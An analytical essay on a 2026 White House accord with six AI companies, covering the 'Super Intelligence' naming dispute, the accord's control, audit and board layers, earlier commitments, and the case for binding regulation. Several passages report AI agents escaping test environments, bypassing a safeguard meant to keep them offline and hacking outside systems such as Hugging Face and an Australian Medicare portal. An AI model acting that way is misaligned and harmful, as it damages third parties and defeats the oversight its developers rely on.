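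Contractors and grant recipients are in between. An agency can specify the vocabulary of a report it pays for. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that American groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive money for fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, because the condition reached beyond the program the government was funding. A university might have to write "SI" on a federal grant form, but a condition that its professors use the term in all their lectures would be very hard to defend.

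### The First Amendment and compelled speech

The government can violate the First Amendment by forcing people to say something, as well as by silencing them. In the leading case, *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), Jehovah's Witnesses objected on religious grounds to a rule that made their children salute the flag at school, and the Supreme Court decided that officials may not force anyone to profess a belief. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Court protected a New Hampshire man who covered the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate. A rule that made Bream say "Super Intelligence" on air would almost certainly fail under these decisions, because it would make her repeat the president's side of a public argument about what the technology is.

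Companies have less protection when they sell things. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in a lawyer's advertisement, as long as the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The legality of a mandatory "SI" label would probably depend on whether judges considered the term purely factual and uncontroversial.

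In 2014, the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that meat labels must name the country where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. But that same year, and again in 2015, it ruled against the SEC, which had required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The requirement concerned minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbors, whose sale had financed armed groups. The court objected to making companies describe their own products in words that implied moral guilt.

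A company that challenged the rule would have a good chance of winning, because the minerals case is a closer comparison than the meat label. The SEC's lawyers would rely on the meat label. They could argue that the order defines "Super Intelligence", so a company that uses the term only confirms that its software fits the definition. This is a respectable argument for a rule limited to official filings. But "super" also describes the software's quality, and many researchers think that description is false for most of the systems the term covers. Trump makes the SEC's argument harder by defending "super" as an accurate description rather than an arbitrary label.

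### Pressure without a legal duty: the Associated Press

The White House can penalize people for using a word it dislikes without making the word illegal. On January 20, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". The AP, a news agency whose style guide many other newsrooms follow, kept the old name and mentioned the new one, because other countries did not have to recognize the change. On February 11, the White House began excluding AP reporters from the Oval Office, and soon from Air Force One, although nobody argued that the AP had broken a law.

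The AP sued three White House officials. In April 2025, Trevor McFadden, a district judge appointed by Trump, ordered the officials to stop excluding the AP over its viewpoint. He reasoned that the White House could keep all journalists out of the Oval Office, but if it admitted some, it could not exclude others over what they wrote. A week later, the White House ended news agencies' guaranteed place in the press pool, the small group of journalists who cover the president in tight spaces. The AP then had to compete with many other outlets for a turn.

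In June 2025, a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to suspend most of McFadden's ruling during the appeal. The majority held that the president may choose his guests, even by viewpoint, in places where he works, such as the Oval Office and Air Force One. It left the ruling in force for the East Room, a much larger room used for events. In July, the full court declined to reverse the panel's decision, and the D.C. Circuit heard arguments on the appeal itself in November.

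On the panel's reasoning, the White House could also stop inviting a reporter to the Oval Office for saying "AI". It could not exclude everyone who uses that term without excluding almost every news outlet. But it could single out one, as it did with the AP, even though Reuters and The New York Times also kept using "Gulf of Mexico". Punishing one prominent outlet may be enough to make others cautious.

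On October 8, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the White House considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" He did not say what would happen to such people (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*). That omission would make the post hard to challenge in court. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may criticize speech and try to persuade people, but may not threaten legal penalties to suppress speech. An insult with no stated consequence is probably permitted, even if a company that depends on federal contracts finds it threatening.

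Some business leaders had already adopted the name or praised it. Elon Musk announced on October 4 that he would rename his AI business from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and a week later he posted a screenshot of its renamed social media account. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told Fox News that he liked "SI" because "artificial" was "not a very flattering thing". Tangermann calls the term a loyalty test. That may be true of some executives, but a person could also sincerely hold Bezos's reason.

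Three days after Trump promised to make the term mandatory, *Trump Demands 'Super Intelligence' Mandate* (Charles, 2026) reported that Fox News hosts, whose viewers include many of his supporters, had vowed to defy him.

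## What six companies promised in the White House accord

As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, the title of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence uses Trump's new name for AI in general. However, the promises in the accord, which is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", apply only to companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company that sells only spam filters would have no commitments under the accord, even though its products count as SI under the new name.

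### The signatories

Trump signed along with four chief executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Greg Brockman signed as president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, which the White House has since listed under the name of its owner, SpaceX. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the main speech at the company's developer conference that day, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That is probably why Brockman signed instead.

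Nearly two dozen technology leaders came to the lunch, so most of the guests did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable companies that did not sign, because both develop large models and joined voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024. The signature page does not show whether they refused or nobody asked them.

Nvidia is an unusual signatory. It mainly sells the chips other companies use to train their models, but it also trains its own models and lets anyone download the weights of many of them.

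### Internal controls

The companies promised "robust internal controls" to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. The controls must also prevent models from hacking into technical systems or accessing them in unintended ways.

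To keep this promise, a company would have to test a model repeatedly during training, for example by checking whether it can find unknown flaws in software or help someone make a nerve agent. After release, the company would have to keep monitoring the model, especially when it works as an agent with access to other computers.

The part about hacking follows embarrassing disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about incidents during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). All three companies had safeguards at the time. The model behind the Hugging Face breach bypassed a mechanism that OpenAI had built to keep it off the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary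 White House AI safety accord*).

"Ensure" is therefore a very demanding word. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, one task in 100,000 involves an attempt to enter a forbidden system, and the controls stop 99% of those attempts. Of the ten attempts a day, about one every ten days would succeed. The company would have broken a promise to prevent all such access, but it might have kept a promise to run good controls. The accord doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate, which would settle whether the company had kept its word.

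The accord also does not define a frontier model or set a level of danger at which a company must act. The companies promised to resolve issues promptly, but each decides for itself what counts as an issue. If tests showed that a model could help design a pathogen, one company might stop training and another might add a filter and continue.

"Deployment" is also unclear, because it may or may not include a powerful model that only a company's own staff use. When a company publishes a model's weights, as Nvidia does, it cannot monitor what people do with the model on their own computers.

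The engineers who run the controls would usually be the first to learn that a model is dangerous. They could report the danger, but the accord gives them no authority to hold back a release.

### An internal team to check the controls

Each company must also "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems. Banks similarly have internal auditors check the work of the staff who manage risk from day to day, since people are often slow to notice flaws in safeguards they built themselves.

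The accord doesn't specify the team's authority beyond the word "empower." A company could comply by letting the team veto releases and having its head report directly to the board, or by appointing three people who can only write memos and who report to the executive in charge of launching products.

According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those employees could not make their superiors act, and a new team with no more power could easily end up in the same position.

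### External auditors

Of the four layers, only the external audit involves people from outside the company. Each signatory promised to work with an independent "auditor or evaluator", who would assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. A company can apparently choose either, though the two do rather different jobs. An evaluator usually tests the model, for instance by trying to make it write malicious code, while an auditor examines the company's procedures and records.

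The accord does not specify who may do this work, how often, or with what access to models and staff. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the text names no outside evaluators. According to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Amodei had made a more specific proposal before the signing, in which outside teams with "employee-like access" could verify that a company follows its own safety practices. The startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, but the accord does not require companies to use it.

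The words "as intended" are a less obvious problem. Accountants distinguish between whether a control is well designed and whether staff carry it out properly, and the accord covers only the second. Suppose a company asks every new model 20 questions about biological weapons and blocks any model that answers more than 15 correctly. An auditor who confirmed that staff asked all 20 and recorded the results honestly could conclude that the control was operating as intended, even if 20 questions are far too few to reveal what the model can do.

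Several critics doubt that the auditors will be independent. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute welcomed the accord but objected that the companies wrote the principles and will hire the auditors. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, asked, "What other trillion-dollar industry marks its own homework?" Human Resources Director cites both comments from Al Jazeera. Walsh overstates the problem slightly, since an outside auditor would do some of the checking. Graylin's objection is stronger because the accord's auditors have no comparable oversight to financial auditors. Listed companies in the United States also choose and pay their auditors, but a public board inspects those auditors and can punish them for poor work.

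Two weeks before he signed, Musk had suggested another form of outside review. He wanted AI companies to let competitors test their models before release, Rubio-Licht reports. His list included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few leading Chinese developers. Rivals have the necessary expertise and little reason to be lenient, but they might exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor or use the tests to learn its secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of this in 2025, when each tested some of the other's public models, but the accord does not require testing by competitors.

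An auditor who found a serious failure could report it or resign in protest, but could not stop the release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen said these tools include standards of measurement, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to fix what the testers find. The signatories promised to fix problems and work on standards, but did not promise to tell any outsiders about a failed check.

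### Board committees

The control teams and the internal and external auditors send their reports to an independent committee of the company's board of directors. The committee must oversee this work and make sure the company fixes any problems. A company would have to choose directors for the committee, define its duties and give it enough technical help to understand the reports.

"Independent" usually means that a director does not work for the company or do substantial business with it, but the accord does not define the term. Directors are also less independent in practice when one person controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could remove directors at the next annual meeting if they held back a model against his wishes.

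Even so, the committee is the best candidate to stop a release, because a board can give orders to a chief executive. The accord does not say that the committee may do this, or that a company needs its approval to release a model, so each company will have to decide how much power to give it. OpenAI's board already has a safety committee that can delay a release.

Deutscher notes that the six companies already followed several of the accord's practices when they signed. The companies still decide whether to release a model, as they did before the accord. The day before the signing, OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model because its own tests had found safety risks, according to *Human Resources Director*.

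### Regular meetings and a possible law

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and to develop safety standards and best practices as their models become more capable. This could be the most useful promise, since shared standards might supply the definitions and thresholds that the four layers lack. But the companies did not settle who calls the meetings, what happens when competitors disagree, or whether the public will see the results.

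Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a standards body by mid-September. Rubio-Licht traces those talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who wanted a US-led organization modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the business. The accord's meetings have no comparable power over companies that ignore the standards.

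The signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into legislation over time. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to turn the agreement into laws or regulations. Basu is more cautious, calling the line a vague reference that keeps a tougher system possible, and this reading fits the wording better. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI.

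The next sentence is firmer because it commits the companies to the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them. None of the six can therefore use inaction in Congress as an excuse for dropping them.

### "Morally binding"

After the lunch, reporters outside the West Wing asked Trump whether the deal was binding. He called it "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he saw in the industry. He also compared the document to "a constitution", Basu reports. Unlike the Constitution, which American courts can enforce, the accord sets no penalty for breaking it and assigns no official to check whether companies comply.

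Trump told the same reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. If he is right, the outside auditors he had just endorsed would have great difficulty examining them. But he may have meant government inspectors, since he then promised that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would "nab" frontier models that are not used for good.

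Two of the signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called the accord "a start". Zuckerberg told reporters that it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Trump also said that the executives had agreed to reduce local opposition to data centers by giving more money to schools or helping to lower energy costs. The accord's four layers don't include this commitment, so the only evidence for it is Trump's statement.

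The companies did not promise to publish an auditor's name, its findings or even the fact that an audit took place. This omission may matter more than the lack of penalties. According to the accord, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but customers might never find out if a company ended its audits.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

All six companies had made voluntary safety promises before. In July 2023, the Biden White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments were non-binding and applied only to future models more capable than those already available, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* explained. Nvidia joined that September. In May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, made further commitments at a summit in Seoul.

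| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Seven American companies | 16 companies from four regions of the world | Six American companies |
| Dangerous capabilities | Test for them before release | Set thresholds for unacceptable risk | Monitor them in training and deployment |
| Outside checks | Outside experts help test models | Outside evaluations, where appropriate | An auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
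| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | With governments, where appropriate | Regular meetings among the companies |
| Publication | Reports on each model's abilities, limits and risks | A safety framework, and how the company follows it | None |
| When to stop | No condition | If the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | No condition |
| Board oversight | None | None specified | An independent committee |

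According to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the companies promised in 2023 to attack their own models in search of dangerous abilities, such as self-replication, and to tell one another about the risks they found. The accord's main advance over the two earlier documents is in how a company organizes this work, with a separate team to check the controls and a board committee to receive the reports.

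The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments on publication and on withholding dangerous models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary at the time, as saying that the companies had agreed not to develop or deploy models if they could not sufficiently reduce the risks. If a company found that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and no safeguard worked, the Seoul commitments would require it not to release the model. Under the accord, the controls would detect the danger, the internal team and the auditor would confirm that the detection works, and the board committee would receive a report. The committee would then have to see that the company fixes the problem, but the accord does not say that the release has to wait.

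The accord did not cancel the Seoul commitments, so companies that signed both are still supposed to keep the older promise.

The evidence on how well companies kept the earlier promises is mixed. The July 2024 article *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* quotes White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson, who was "grateful for the progress" companies had made. Her praise is weak evidence because she worked for the administration that had obtained the promises. A more concrete result was the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit for discussing AI safety that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded after signing.

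*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each of the 2023 promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero, so the study measures disclosure better than safety. The accord's auditors could in principle check such secret measures, but outsiders would learn little unless the companies published the results.

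Most of the leading Seoul signatories published a safety framework, though not always on time. xAI had only a draft by the February 2025 deadline, then missed its own May date for the final version, which appeared in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety document for the model. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, but Google said it was keeping them. The lawmakers could make the accusation only because Google had promised to be open about its safety work, and the accord gives lawmakers much less to hold a company to.

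### Steps since the signing

The government first had to decide who would deal with the companies. Deutscher reports that on the day of the signing, Trump mentioned a possible ten-person safety committee. On October 4, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

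Two months later, on December 3, Clayton and other officials met representatives of all six companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, citing a White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls.

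The promise about the board is weaker, since each company says only that it "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by January 31 to review compliance, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Semafor concluded that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", according to an excerpt in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That seems right, because a company without an auditor on January 1 will clearly have missed a date it agreed to. The hiring deadline also implies that at least some of the six companies still had no auditor under the accord two months after promising one.

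The order of the dates is odd, however, because the auditors will start up to a month before the companies must have standards for them to check. A board committee could meet on the day the standards take effect, when there would be almost no compliance to review. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

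## Cooperation with AI companies or binding regulation

The accord is not legally binding, so a company that breaks its promise to hire an auditor by December 31 will not violate any law. The Trump administration wanted a non-binding accord. On the day of the signing, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump promised the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

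Others want binding rules. They include members of both parties in Congress, the UN secretary-general and even the chief executives of two companies that signed the accord.

### The administration's case

The engineers who train a frontier model watch it change for months and know where its safeguards are weak. A government inspector would arrive late and depend on those engineers for explanations. Trump made roughly this point after the lunch, when he told reporters that outsiders would find it hard to get into the models.

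Detailed rules also age quickly. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Lawmakers had to add such rules before they adopted the act in 2024, and the rules began to apply only in August 2025.

The accord, by contrast, took about a week. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Zuckerberg started thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before the signing. A statute or treaty would take longer. But this account also supports the critics, because it means that one of the signatories helped design the promises.

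The administration accepts some regulation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) preferred to regulate particular industries and uses by updating existing rules, so that companies can predict what the law will require. The officials who already regulate medical devices would then regulate a hospital's diagnostic software. This approach works less well for an AI agent that escapes a test environment and gets into someone else's computers, because no industry regulator is responsible for that.

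Trump's officials care most about the argument from competition with China. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the White House sees winning the AI race as an "existential priority". It also describes a 2025 speech in Paris in which Vance urged countries to build AI and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, a rival government may end up controlling the most powerful systems, and the delay would not make the world safer.

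Kratsios took this position to the UN Security Council on September 23. He rejected any "globalist" system for controlling SI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, a Turkish report of the speech. He saw no reason to pause development or constrain it through new international bodies, and wanted each country to make its own rules. The best argument for his view is that a treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but training a forbidden model looks much like any other heavy computing from outside a data center.

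When Sacks defended the accord by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility", he assumed that they have their own reasons to be careful. Huang gave one such reason at the White House when he said, in remarks that Basu quotes, that "safety is how trust is earned". Customers will leave a company whose agents damage their files, but market pressure is weakest when a product harms people who never bought it. The AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked, could not have protected itself by choosing a more careful supplier.

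### The orders of December 2025 and June 2026

The Trump administration cooperates with AI companies partly by opposing state AI laws. According to Mollenkamp's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directs federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to certain federal funds, including money for broadband. Trump signed the order after supporters of a federal law overriding state AI laws had failed to get one through Congress.

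His argument for the order is reasonable, since fifty sets of rules would burden a small company more than a large one. But the order does not replace the state laws it targets with a federal safety rule. Mollenkamp reports that a White House official gave House members few details of the national standard the order was supposed to lead to. Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026) reports that the officials' campaign against state and local rules drew criticism at two House hearings in January.

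The June order, number 14409, came out of a dispute inside the White House. That spring, Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed alarming security flaws in widely used software. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The tech industry and other White House officials objected, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

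Trump canceled a May 21 ceremony to sign a version of the order because he worried that the policy could reduce America's advantage, Fortune (2026) reported. Sacks had raised concerns about its effect on the industry, according to the Washington news site NOTUS. The order Trump signed on June 2 sets up a process in which the government can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release. Selected partners can also get early access to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

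Companies can refuse to take part. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order doesn't compel them to share information about their latest models. The White House described the approach as working "hand-in-hand with American industry". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, objected that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review".

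The administration announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework for these examinations, but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent in edits, according to an August article in Fortune (2026). Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner of Virginia, wrote to ask for details about what they called an "unpredictable approach". Companies can usefully correct technical errors, but without the text, nobody outside the administration and the companies can tell whether the edits did this or removed inconvenient tests.

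### The case for binding rules

Voluntary promises are hard to keep once they become expensive. Suppose a three-month delay for safety work would cost a company $3 billion if its rivals kept releasing models, but only $500 million if they waited too, and that the company values the accidents it would avoid at $1 billion. Waiting alone would leave it $2 billion worse off, while waiting together would leave it $500 million better off. Companies in this position all want everyone to wait, but none wants to wait alone. Voluntary promises don't solve this problem because any company can abandon them, but a law that requires every company to wait can.

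Sam Altman and Dario Amodei made a similar argument to the Security Council at the meeting where Kratsios spoke. According to Swartz's *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (2026), both said that companies' restraint would not be enough. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman said labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that he asked for international standards and "accurate and speedy" incident reporting.

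*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismiss such warnings as overblown or self-serving. Some independent experts also suspect the companies' motives. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators said that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. Even if the suspicion is right, it is a reason to keep companies from writing the rules rather than to have no rules.

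The critics' strongest evidence came from the summer's incidents. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents from their own testing.

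None of this had led to a federal penalty when the companies signed the accord, and the consumer-protection investigation came later. Existing law is poorly suited to such cases. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, so a company whose AI agent broke into a computer during a test can argue that no person intended it. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but order 14365 puts state rules of this kind at risk.

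António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argued in November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. He called for common ways to evaluate frontier systems and for independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### Warner's blocked bill

Warner tried to turn the critics' main demand into law in late September. His bill would require safety testing before companies release new AI models, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). A single Republican senator blocked it by objecting on September 29, the day of the White House lunch.

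The Senate can pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote only if no senator objects, so one objection is enough to block it. Senators use this shortcut for minor bills, and sometimes for major ones when they want to make an opponent block them in public. Two of Warner's other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate that week. The objection shows that support for mandatory testing was not unanimous, but it does not show whether a majority supported it. Warner vowed to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

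Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has made the broader case against such rules. At a hearing described by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he treated even testing programs as unnecessary at best and called government guidance documents "something out of Orwell". He also mocked the idea that engineers need officials to teach them best practices. That is a fair warning about officials who know less than the people they advise, but it is a weaker argument against required testing, because an engineer who knows how to fix a model may still work for an executive who wants to release it before it is fixed.

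### Whether companies accept costs without a law

OpenAI has made real sacrifices. According to its November document *Managing frontier AI risk*, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August, it had announced a two-week pause in some training. Basu reports that Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

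However, ABC News notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace. Both had said they would slow down if they recognized a threat, so the releases did not necessarily break a promise, but each company decided for itself whether a threat existed.

The financial pressure will probably grow. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". At a valuation of $2 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $20 billion, far more than any audit would.

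The signatories also disagree about the danger. Rugaber and colleagues report that Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for caution, while Huang and Zuckerberg played down fears of runaway AI. A company whose leader doubts the danger is less likely to pay for protection against it, and its rivals know this. So far, companies have been willing to stop for a week or two after an embarrassing failure, but none has accepted a long delay while its competitors moved ahead.

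### Whether the government has the expertise

In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute at NIST and its British counterpart tested new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The 2024 tests depended on the companies' consent, so they show that federal officials can evaluate frontier models when they have access, but not that they could do so if a company resisted.

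Outsiders can also find problems that a company plays down in its own report. In October, the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked. The administration is right that companies know more than outsiders, but METR's experience suggests that outsiders can learn much of what they are missing if they are given access.

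Hassett's comparison with medicines is useful here too, because a regulator's expertise depends partly on money. The Food and Drug Administration was slow to approve drugs in the 1980s, partly because it had too few scientists. In 1992, Congress let it charge drug companies fees to hire more, and the typical approval time for a new drug fell by roughly half over the next decade. AI evaluators are harder to hire than chemists, however, because the companies they would inspect can pay them millions of dollars.

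Aviation, one of Guterres's examples, is a less reassuring precedent than he implied. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after officials had failed to understand how powerful a new flight-control program was. The legal requirement did not help much when the regulator relied on the company to say whether it had complied. A law on AI testing would need to fund independent staff as well as require the tests.

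### How much a delay would matter against China

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public models from American companies. A mandatory 30-day review before each release would cut that lead from about 90 days to 60. The loss would not accumulate, because developers could train the next model while officials reviewed the last one. Chinese developers who train on American models' answers would also have to wait longer for those answers.

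A halt in training would set the United States back much more. If American companies stopped for six months and Chinese labs kept their pace, China would end up about three months ahead. Warner's bill was about testing before release, though opponents of regulation often argue as if every safety rule were a halt in training. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) reports his argument that the United States can adopt stronger safety rules without losing the race. Whether he is right depends largely on how long the tests take. A four-month review would use up the whole public lead.

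Trump's claim that the United States leads "by a lot" weakens the argument against a short review, since a month's delay matters less when the lead is large. Access to chips may matter more than either side's timetable for testing. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers.

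China also regulates its own companies. Since August 2023, it has required a security assessment before companies offer many kinds of AI service to the public, though officials care at least as much about political content as about safety. In November 2026, its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" stood out even beside the position of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. These measures count against the view that China has no AI rules, but they don't prove that it would keep to a treaty.

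### What voters told Quinnipiac

Quinnipiac University polled 1,032 registered voters from September 24 to 27, between Trump's UN speech and the signing of the accord. 71% said they would be more likely to back a candidate who favored stricter guardrails on AI, and 16% preferred one who favored expanding it. In a random sample of this size, sampling error would rarely exceed about three percentage points for either figure, which is too little to reverse the result.

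The strength of that opinion is harder to judge. Voters were not choosing between the accord and Warner's bill, and "guardrails" could mean protecting children from chatbots or testing models for biological weapons. People can also hold a view without voting on it, and after the November elections, the newsletter Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

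### The Super Intelligence Force

Before his UN speech, Trump said he would form an "AI Force", while still calling fears about AI a hoax. By the time he announced its members on October 4, he had renamed it to match his new term for AI.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, which makes him a less surprising choice. He has experience of regulating companies and of the financial auditors on whom the accord's auditors are loosely modeled. As intelligence director, he oversees agencies that know a great deal about hacking and China. But he has no general power over American businesses, and Congress has barred the CIA, one of the agencies Trump said would "nab" misused models, from exercising police or subpoena powers.

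The Force cannot fine a company or forbid a release, because Congress did not create it. It can ask companies to cooperate and remind them that the government buys their products and controls where Nvidia may sell its chips. The December meeting shows that requests can work, since the six signatories left with dates for their auditors and internal teams. A better test will come when an auditor reports a serious fault in a model that a company is about to launch.

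### Congress after the elections

Senators had been working on a bipartisan bill well before the accord. The September draft would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed over how far to go. By the morning of the White House lunch, it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

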